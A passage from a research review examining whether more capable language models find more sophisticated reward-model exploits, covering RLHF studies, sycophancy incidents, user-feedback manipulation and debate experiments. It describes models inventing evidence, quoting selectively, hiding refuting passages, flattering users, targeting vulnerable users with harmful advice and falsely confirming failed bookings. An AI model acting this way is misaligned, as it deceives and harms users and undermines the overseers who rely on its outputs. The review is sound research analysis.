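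Against Thinking judges, the largest policy reached the highest peak gold rating, but its rating also began to fall earliest. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. On this Elo scale, a drop of that size means that the gold evaluator would prefer the step-460 policy's story to the step-320 policy's only about 15% of the time.

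Against judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies earned higher gold ratings, and the largest policy's rating was still near its peak at step 450. So the early decline depends on the kind of judge as well as the policy. It doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured the peak by KL distance instead of training steps. The 8-billion-parameter policy may have covered the same distance in fewer steps. The surviving KL records from these runs are too uncertain to show whether it did, and each configuration had only one run. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they don't claim to have shown it.

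In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested larger policies, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The policies answered medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against a list of criteria, known as a rubric. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided a better check on the answers. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini that all three panel members rejected. The rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

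The three policies ended with similar scores from GPT-4o-mini, but the panel scored the larger ones higher, so their proxy-gold gap was smaller. The exploitation rate still rose equally for all three. Judging by the panel's scores, the larger policies did more real work, but the share of false credit among new gains was about the same across policies.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 false credits from four runs by type of error, but only for the policy with 7 billion parameters. In 36%, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In about 35%, the verifier credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related point. These proportions barely changed during training. They were also nearly the same when GPT-OSS-120B, a much more accurate verifier, replaced GPT-4o-mini, although the number of false credits fell to about a seventh.

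This stability gives the simplicity hypothesis only limited support, because the categories describe the verifier's errors and not what the policy did to cause them. An answer carefully written to imply a claim without making it would be sorted with a careless omission. The larger policies weren't included in the sorting, so it can't show whether the mix of errors changes with size.

Their results with the better verifier suggest that even a simple exploit can survive a stronger evaluator. After training against GPT-OSS-120B, judges using the rubric preferred the trained medical policy on 86% of prompts, while the same judges without the rubric preferred the original policy on 78%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The policy's answers became 2.8 times as long, more complete and less accurate. Adding material is a simple exploit,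 but it survived a more careful verifier because the rubric put little weight on avoiding padding or falsehood. Survival is therefore evidence of sophistication only if the new evaluator corrects the error that the policy exploits.

| Study | Policies compared | Point of comparison | Result for larger policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion parameters | Equal KL distance | Nearly the same gap and peak |
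| Pan and colleagues | Networks differing in size by factors of 100 to 10,000 | End of training | Lower true reward for five of nine proxies |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters | Equal penalty strength | Less overoptimization and less reliance on length |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Equal training steps | Earlier decline with Thinking judges only |
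| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters | Successive checkpoints | Same rise in exploitation rate, higher panel score |

### A very capable policy and a one-word trick

All of these policies are much smaller than the models that companies deploy. Outsiders seldom learn what the reward model favored when a deployed model was trained, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from the reward for its "Nerdy" personality. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, so they mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses.

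To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also spread.

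This exploit is very unsophisticated. It takes one word, works on almost any topic, and doesn't require steps that build on each other. It was specific to a quirk of one reward model, but only in the way that the claw's position was specific to one camera. It also didn't hold up under closer scrutiny, since users and employees noticed it.

The case shows that capable policies can still use simple tricks that earn reward, but it is much weaker evidence that they use only simple tricks. An odd word is easy to notice and search for, and OpenAI's investigation began because people had already complained about the model's verbal habits. An exploit in the structure of an argument would not have been exposed this way. The growth of the habit from one model to the next also doesn't test the effect of capability. OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered the training data by the time it published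 its account, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

### Equal gaps and different exploits

The goblin trick and an elaborate deception could raise a reward model's score by the same amount, and a proxy-gold gap measures only that amount. A step in the proof that Aouad and colleagues used to bound the gold gain gives a mathematical reason to expect the amount to be similar for policies of different sizes. If a score is normally distributed over the starting policy's answers, with standard deviation σ, then a new policy at a KL distance of K can raise the average score by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

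The same limit applies if the score is the reward model's error, meaning the proxy score minus the gold score. At a distance of 5.9 nats, the gap can be at most about 3.4 times the standard deviation of the error over the starting policy's answers. The formula doesn't include the policy's size or the complexity of its exploits, so the gaps for a large policy and a small one have about the same limit at the same distance if the errors vary about as much over each policy's answers.

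Elaborate exploits could break this pattern if they are rare and earn far more reward than a normal distribution would allow. Making a policy always give an answer that it originally gave with probability p takes a KL distance of at least −ln p. That minimum is 11.5 nats for a policy that originally produces the exploit once in 100,000 answers, and 4.6 nats for a stronger policy that produces it once in 100. If such an exploit accounted for most of the gap, the gap should appear at a smaller KL distance for the stronger policy. Gao and colleagues saw no such shift between 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. This is modest evidence that their larger policy didn't start out much more likely to produce a highly rewarded, elaborate exploit.

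It is modest because the gap is an average. If a policy used an elaborate exploit in 1% of its answers, and each use added an error of five standard deviations, the gap would grow by 0.05 standard deviations. A difference that small would be hard to see in a plot of two training runs, even if that 1% contained the most worrying answers. To detect it, researchers would have to sort the exploits of small and large policies by kind and test them on a corrected evaluator.

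The gap also misses any exploit that works on the gold evaluator. In the story-writing experiments, the gold evaluator gave a high rating to a policy that began 94% of its outputs with the same line, and no human readers checked whether the rating was deserved. The exploitation rate has the same limit because it counts only credits that every panel member rejects. If a larger policy learned to fool both the proxy and the gold evaluator, its gap would shrink and its gold score would rise, just as they would if it had learned to do the task better.

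## Training against human approval

In most of the reward-model experiments, neither the proxy nor the gold evaluator was a person. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with RLHF, paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, and compared their judgments with the correct answers.

### Readers with three minutes and programmers with ten

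One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The policy chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The gold reward was correctness, which meant choosing the same answer as people with no time limit on QuALITY and writing a program that passed every test on APPS. Both policies had 7 billion parameters.

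For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models in separate runs: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies. For APPS, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how raters checked programs. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. As a proxy for human approval, Wen and colleagues therefore gave full reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The proxy's correlation with the human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two humans and 0.49 for the full set of tests.

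The 35 QuALITY raters were experienced readers who could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python rated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the policy had produced an output.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
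|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after training | 41.0% and 65.1% | 46.7% and 70.2% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. Wen and colleagues report that the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, rose by 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS. Those figures are percentage points, and the relative increase was about 60% for both. The comparison covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

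Lack of effort doesn't explain the rise in false positives either. QuALITY raters used their full three minutes for both versions of the policy, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness instead of the proxy. Those policies became more accurate, and their false positive rate rose much less, which suggests that most of the rise came from optimizing a flawed proxy rather than from reward training itself.

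### How sophisticated the tactics were

Wen and colleagues read the raters' explanations to find out what had misled them. On QuALITY, both the original and the trained policy invented evidence, but the trained policy's was more convincing, while the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case, the trained policy persuaded a rater with made-up statistics. It also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it defended the same answer throughout, whereas the original sometimes switched from one answer to the other. On APPS, the trained policy wrote wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests a rater tried, while the original's typically failed the first. The trained policy's programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for.

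Wen and colleagues didn't grade these tactics for sophistication. The table applies the three marks of sophistication to their examples.

| Tactic | Dependent steps | Fit to the evaluator | Survival under a more careful evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing quotations or statistics | One | Loose; works on any hurried reader | Low; searching the passage exposes it |
| Quoting real passages selectively | About two | Loose | Moderate; the quotations are genuine, but a full reading can refute them |
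| Arguing consistently for a wrong answer | Several sentences that must agree | Loose | Moderate; a reader with enough time can refute it |
| Passing only simple tests | One or two | Closer; works on raters who test with small inputs | Low; the full set of tests exposes it |
| Writing code that is hard to read | One | Closer; works on raters who check by reading | Low; thorough tests don't depend on readability |

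Most of these exploits fool people better than longer or more confident answers do, but none of them needs a long plan. The programs look the most calculated. In one pair of wrong programs, the original policy's program passed 58.1% of the full tests, but its clear layout let raters see that it had missed a condition. The trained policy's program passed only 32.6%, but its control flow was so tangled that the raters relied on three tests of their own, all of which it passed.

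Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that the proxy rewarded programs that handle small, ordinary inputs, and such programs pass most simple tests, whoever writes them. The proxy scored code only by running it, so training couldn't have favored tangled code for confusing readers. The tangle was most likely a side effect that made the raters' job harder.

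### The missing story

The QuALITY result has a more serious problem. While trying to build on the experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, noticed that each of their trained policies gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time. They then examined the code and found that training had omitted most of the information needed to answer correctly.

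The reward model received a question, two possible answers and an argument, but not the story. It could reward convincing arguments, but it gave the same argument the same score whichever answer the story supported. The policy received only the beginning of the story, because the code cut it to fit a limit of 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still settled the questions, and it classified about 88% of them as insufficient. When a policy can't find the right answer, it can raise its reward only by arguing better for a guess.

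They add that the original paper mentions neither problem. An appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper does list the reward model's inputs, which don't include the story, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission.

The programming runs had milder versions of the same problem. The code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues think these problems could explain part of the programming result, but would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of it.

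They reran only one of the three setups, QuALITY with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human study. With the original code, the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before it answered and changed the reward model's prompt to tell it to distrust quotations that weren't in the story. After these changes, accuracy rose from below 50% to at least 70%, and the original pattern disappeared.

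One run by Chandna and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in this setup. In that run, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that couldn't see them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell while the proxy reward rose. So the new model or the new prompts had already removed the fall, and Chandna and colleagues didn't test which.

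They counted a run as reward hacking only if the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell. But a policy whose proxy reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance is also earning reward without doing the task. The run with shortened stories could therefore have contained the same kind of persuasive guessing, even though it didn't meet their definition.

### What is left of the finding

The two groups agree more than the re-examination's title suggests. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that user feedback has already had this effect in production systems. But they dispute that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid raters, and think the reported effect sizes are probably much too high.

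Their post includes a reply from the original authors, who stand by their claim. They say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, and that they never prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text. They also point out that popular training software often truncates inputs, though they agree the largest laboratories probably have the resources to avoid this.

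The comparison with hurried raters is reasonable up to a point, but a person with three minutes can still search for a quotation, while the reward model couldn't check anything. The reply also doesn't justify making the policy unable to read the story. Evaluators' inability to check every output is a real oversight problem, but withholding source material from the policy creates a different one.

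The human measurements still hold after the re-examination. Real raters accepted more wrong outputs after training, and in the programming task this happened with a proxy that closely matched how they checked programs. The QuALITY result now supports only the narrower claim that a 7-billion-parameter policy learns to argue persuasively for its guesses when it can't find the answer and its evaluator can't check it. Even so, blind selection can evidently make wrong answers more convincing without a large policy or any intention to deceive.

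The rerun leaves open whether raters would still accept more of the remaining wrong answers. Suppose their false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did with the general reward in the original study. If accuracy also rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted would fall from about 24% to about 20%, because there would be fewer wrong answers. Better access to the honest answer can therefore reduce the total harm even as the remaining exploits become more persuasive.

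Neither study compares a weak policy with a strong one. The rerun used a newer model, but it also changed the information and the prompts, so it doesn't show that greater capability caused the improvement. The rerun mainly supports the earlier argument that exploits compete with honest work, because the policy learned to answer correctly once it could read the story and its evaluator could check the answer.

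### Agreement as the easiest exploit

A policy that lacks better arguments can simply agree with the rater. Sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, is about as simple an exploit as making answers longer. It takes one step, such as confirming a person's opinion or praising their plan. It works on many people and requires no information about them beyond what they have just written.

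Sycophancy can get past a developer's checks. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

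As with the goblin habit, a highly capable policy learned a very simple exploit. Agreement was a much better exploit than a strange word because many raters liked it. It survived OpenAI's evaluations because they didn't test for it, so its survival doesn't indicate much sophistication. Its survival also doesn't show what the same policy would have learned if agreement hadn't been rewarded.

### Two users in a hundred

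Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a policy can learn from user ratings beyond agreeing with users in general. Their main policy was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The conversations covered four situations: a user with a harmful habit, one who wants to book something, one considering a risky action, and one with strong political views.

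After each round, the researchers trained the policy on the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. This is close to pure blind selection, because the policy could find new behavior only through random variation in its replies. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds. For example, the policy told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small dose of heroin before an important dinner was a great idea.

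In these runs, every user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the harmful-habit conversations manipulable, meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. The other users rewarded good advice. The policy also received notes describing manipulable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and treat the rest properly. In one test with two user profiles that differed only in the character traits listed, the policy offered the independent man help with his anger and told the gullible one to yell at his staff and family more often.

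Selection can easily teach a model to single out 2% of users, even though the behavior looks calculated. The good examples are the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, or 6.25%. If training ranks all the conversations together, as the published algorithm does, the 2% of users who are manipulable could supply up to about a third of those examples. Each example from these users pairs a harmful reply with a note calling the user gullible, so the update can directly strengthen the connection between the two.

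### A capable policy or a visible cue

Whether targeting pays depends on how well the policy can recognize the right users. Let p be the probability that a user is manipulable, given everything the policy can see. If a harmful reply gains g in reward with a manipulable user and loses l with anyone else, it pays on average when

p · g > (1 − p) · l

With no cue, p is 0.02, so the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. With a reliable cue, p is close to 1 for the marked users and close to 0 for the others, so almost any gain is enough to make targeting the marked users worthwhile. A policy needs little skill to use a cue that is written in its prompt.

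In another experiment, Williams and colleagues tested whether the cue had to describe vulnerability. Half the users were manipulable, and the only difference in the notes was that manipulable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned to target users who liked red, faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained policy more careful at first. The policy could target users by color without understanding why a person might be easy to manipulate, so the 2% result is not good evidence that it had such an understanding.

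Capability matters more when the cues are faint. Williams and colleagues also removed the notes and made the two groups' first messages either subtly different or identical. With subtle differences, the policy struggled to tell users apart in a single exchange but did better with a second message. In these two conditions, 75% of conversations with manipulable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

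Half the users in these experiments were manipulable. If only 2% had been, and the policy had told users apart equally well, about 7% of its harmful conversations would have been with manipulable users. If a harmful reply gained as much reward with a manipulable user as it lost with any other user, such replies would have lowered the policy's total reward, so training would probably have discouraged them. The experiments at 2% all relied on an explicit note to tell users apart. Inferring the same thing from a user's writing style would take finer judgment, and a more capable policy should be better at this.

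By the three marks, this targeting is unusual. It takes one step, since the policy only has to pick between two kinds of reply. It fits its evaluators very closely, because the policy adjusts to each one it meets. It also survived two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, on which the policy trained with 2% manipulable users scored no differently from the original model. But those tests contained no notes about gullible users, so the behavior probably had nothing to trigger it. A test that included such notes would probably expose it at once.

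Paid raters are harder to target in this way. As Williams and colleagues point out, the policy usually knows nothing about the rater who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When a chatbot remembers its users, the policy has far more information about each one to exploit.

### When misleading is optimal, and when search finds it

Some exploits work on every rater because no rater can see everything the policy did. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and the user couldn't see the error message. Users tended to give low ratings when the policy mentioned the error. The policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to continue as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the user might not want to go after all.

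Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed this kind of situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, raters score what they believe happened, given what they saw. The value that raters assign to a policy is then

believed value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which raters judge it too favorably and too harshly. Suppose that one policy is the best according to the ratings, but another is truly better. The first has at least as high a believed value and a lower true value, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. Compared with the truly best policy, it must make raters overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the two possibilities deceptive inflation and overjustification. Overjustification means giving up real value to make good work more visible, for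 example by filling a reply with proof that each step succeeded.

The booking lie is a case of deceptive inflation. Suppose an honest report of the error is worth 0 to the user, and a false confirmation is worth −1 because the user turns up and has no table. If the user believes the confirmation and values a table at 1, they rate the lie at 1, which overestimates its true value by 2. Lying is optimal under those ratings, and getting better at honest work doesn't change that while the tool is broken.

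The theorem describes the best policy under the ratings, regardless of how capable the trained policy is, but doesn't establish whether training will reach that policy. The false confirmation takes one sentence, so even an 8-billion-parameter policy found it within a few rounds. A deception that needed forged emails, a fake reservation number and consistent answers to later questions might earn higher ratings, but a weak policy would almost never sample it.

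Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, this stopped the policy from learning to claim false success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but was worried about reading subtitles. The policy replied that subtitles can be tiring and that a short film might be a better start, without mentioning the booking error.

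This small case fits the argument that patching an evaluator selects for subtler exploits. The new behavior survived a filter that caught the old one, and a user would find it harder to notice because nothing in the reply is plainly false. But it appeared without the policy becoming more capable, and it takes no more steps than the lie. The policy had also used it before Williams and colleagues added the filter, so training only had to make it more common.

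In exploratory runs, Williams and colleagues trained the policy over as many as ten exchanges, which might allow longer deceptions, but harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with one or two exchanges. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They may be right, but the exploits they have found so far take one or two exchanges.

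They also trained Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and concluded that a variety of safety-trained models can learn to exploit user feedback. The two hypotheses disagree about more than how quickly harmful behavior spreads in models of different sizes. If the larger models merely learned the same false confirmation sooner, that would support the simplicity hypothesis. If they could identify manipulable users from faint cues that the smaller models missed, their exploits would be more closely tailored to individual evaluators, as the capability hypothesis predicts.

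## Persuasive wrong answers in debate and consultancy

The raters who accepted more wrong answers after RLHF judged policies of only one size. Experiments on debate and consultancy come closer to testing the two hypotheses, because advocates of very different strength argued to the same judge. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer it has been assigned, while in debate two models argue for opposite answers.

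Researchers designed these experiments to find out how a weak judge could supervise a more knowledgeable model. The proxy reward is the judge's verdict and the gold reward is the correct answer, so a wrong answer that persuades the judge is an exploit. The setting also resembles everyday use of a model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

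### A judge who can't read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions from QuALITY about science fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, and paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds got wrong.

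The advocates could read the story, but the judge saw only the question and the two answers. Over three rounds, the advocates wrote arguments and quoted the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. In debate, both sides wrote at the same time and could respond to each other from the second round on. In consultancy, the judge could question the single advocate between rounds. This consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when. Each transcript had a 900-word limit, so a consultant had twice as many words per round as a debater.

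These are the accuracy rates with the strongest advocates, which were versions of GPT-4-Turbo:

| Judge | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo did little better with a consultant than by guessing.

### Making the advocates stronger

Khan and colleagues made advocates more persuasive mainly through best-of-n sampling. In each round, a model wrote up to 32 arguments for its assigned answer. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, scored how likely each argument made that answer look, and the highest-scoring argument went into the transcript. The procedure was the same whether the assigned answer was correct or incorrect.

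They built 20 debaters from four language models, some with best-of-n and some with a step in which the model revised its argument after criticism. The debaters then met in a tournament. Khan and colleagues converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. The choice of language model affected the rating most. Drawing more arguments also helped, though for GPT-4-Turbo the benefit leveled off at 16 arguments.

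Each debater also received one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for correct answers, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

With consultants, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as n increased. The judge sided with the consultant more often, but consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for right ones. Results were similar in a smaller experiment with human judges. They found consultants based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 less persuasive than those based on GPT-4-Turbo, and their verdicts were less accurate after debates between the weaker models.

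### Why the same skill had opposite effects

Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for correct answers and poorly for wrong ones, so optimization can improve arguments for wrong answers more. They add that optimization may also let consultants explore deceptive approaches. The first explanation could account for the result even if the consultants learned nothing about deception.

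Suppose a judge accepts a consultant's answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is s + a for a right consultant and s − a for a wrong one. Here a is the advantage of having the truth on one's side, and s is the effect of any technique that works equally well for true and false answers, such as a confident tone. In a debate, the judge compares the two sides, so the right side wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2a)) and s cancels out. With a fixed at 1, raising s has these effects:

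| s | Right consultant accepted | Wrong consultant accepted | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 88% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 61% | 88% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 55% | 88% |

From the first row to the last, the wrong consultant gains 61 percentage points and the right one gains 25. The technique is equally useful to both, but the right consultant has less left to gain. So a technique as crude as sounding sure can produce the pattern that Khan and colleagues saw in consultancy.

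It can't produce their result in debate, where a higher s changes nothing. Accuracy rises there only if stronger advocates also raise a, meaning that they benefit more from being right. A likely reason is that an advocate that searches a story well should find better evidence for the true answer, since there is usually more of it. Stronger debaters did use more verified quotations and longer ones, while weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations.

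Another test varied whether advocates could quote, argue, or do both. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when they could only quote, less accurately when they could do both, and least accurately when they could only argue. The arguments evidently helped the wrong side more than the right one.

### How wrong consultants misled people

The consultants' tactics went a little beyond tone. Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer, which happened in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The consultant quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would refute it, even when the judge asked about them. In another 14%, the judge accepted the consultant's answer without plausible evidence.

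The policy that Wen and colleagues trained also quoted selectively, but these consultants had to withhold the contrary passages under questioning as well. This works even when the judge asks good questions, because a dishonest consultant hiding contrary evidence can give the same reply as an honest one who has none. An opponent who has read the story can expose the tactic in one sentence. In 67% of the failed debates, one cause was that the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.

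This is only slightly more sophisticated than padding an answer. The error analysis covers only strong consultants, so it doesn't show whether stronger models hide evidence more skillfully or just write more convincing arguments around the same omission.

Khan and colleagues also found a cruder exploit, writing longer arguments. When they told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo rated the longer arguments higher, sometimes above shorter and more truthful ones. They had to set strict word limits in their main experiments to block this exploit. Without the limits, some of the apparent gain from stronger models might just have come from length.

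### A less agreeable judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained advocates to persuade instead of selecting among their arguments. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on transcripts of earlier debates. The model then wrote two speeches for each turn, and training favored the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side at the end. They trained a debater and a consultant separately in this way, using questions from QuALITY.

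Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge after fine-tuning it on human verdicts. Without the fine-tuning, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultant was trained to persuade. They note that the judge in the earlier experiments agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before training and about 50% afterwards, but the consultant's skill had no clear relationship with the judge's accuracy.

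This seems to conflict with the results of Khan and colleagues, whose consultants lowered accuracy. The experiments differ in several ways, including model size, optimization method and the judge's chance to ask questions, but how often the judge agrees with the consultant may explain most of the conflict. If a judge agrees 90% of the time, then even if it accepts every right answer, it must also accept 80% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. A judge that agrees half the time has no such limit. With a at 0.75, the formula from the previous table gives an accuracy of about 66% when the judge agrees 36% of the time and 68% when it agrees 50% of the time, a difference that would be hard to tell from noise.

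A consultant's wrong answers can become more convincing without changing the judge's accuracy. The judge's average accuracy in consultancy was 68%. If it was the same before and after training, the judge accepted about 18% of wrong answers before and 32% after, while acceptance of right answers rose from 54% to 68%. These changes cancel out in the accuracy figure, but someone worried about persuasive errors would care much more about the rise in accepted wrong answers.

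To test why debate works better than a single consultant, Arnesen and colleagues also gave the judge speeches from two consultants arguing for opposite answers. The consultants never saw each other's arguments, so neither could rebut the other. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in debate, so most of debate's benefit came from seeing a case for each answer. Refutation added little, either because the debaters did it badly or because the judge didn't use it. The debate results therefore provide hardly any evidence that these models could build or refute a long chain of argument.

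### Other tasks, and consultants that believe their answer

Advocates who have read a story hidden from the judge have an unusual advantage, because the judge can check only quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions, which also covered mathematics, logic, science and images. In most of these, the judge saw everything the advocates saw but was a weaker model. Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy on all nine sets.

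Stronger debaters made less difference than in the earlier work. Accuracy rose somewhat with the debaters' ratings when the judge depended on them for the text, but the pattern was weaker on questions the judge could work out itself. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments raised a debater's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy, as one would expect from a technique that helps both sides equally. The advantage of arguing for the correct answer also didn't grow as clearly with rating as it had for Khan and colleagues, so their result may be partly specific to QuALITY.

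In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated many models both as debaters trying to get past a judge and as the judge, and plotted the two ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but debater ratings stayed flat. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth both ratings were mostly flat.

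Engels and colleagues expected a flat line because debate is adversarial. If a stronger model argues both sides better, its gains can offset each other. A flat line could also mean that capability doesn't make models more persuasive. The result is encouraging for debate as a method of supervision, but it doesn't show much about how well the same models would do without an opponent.

| Study | What made advocates stronger | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate |
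|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Better models, selection among arguments | Fell | Rose |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Training on the judge's confidence | No clear change | Rose by 4 points |
| Kenton and colleagues | Better models, selection among four arguments | Not tested | Rose slightly with better models, mainly on reading tasks |
| Engels and colleagues | Better models | Not tested | Debater rating flat, judge rating rose |

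All the consultancy figures so far depend on making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A deployed model usually argues for the answer it considers correct, and a more capable model is correct more often. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. These answers were right for 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions without a hidden text and 71% of those with images.

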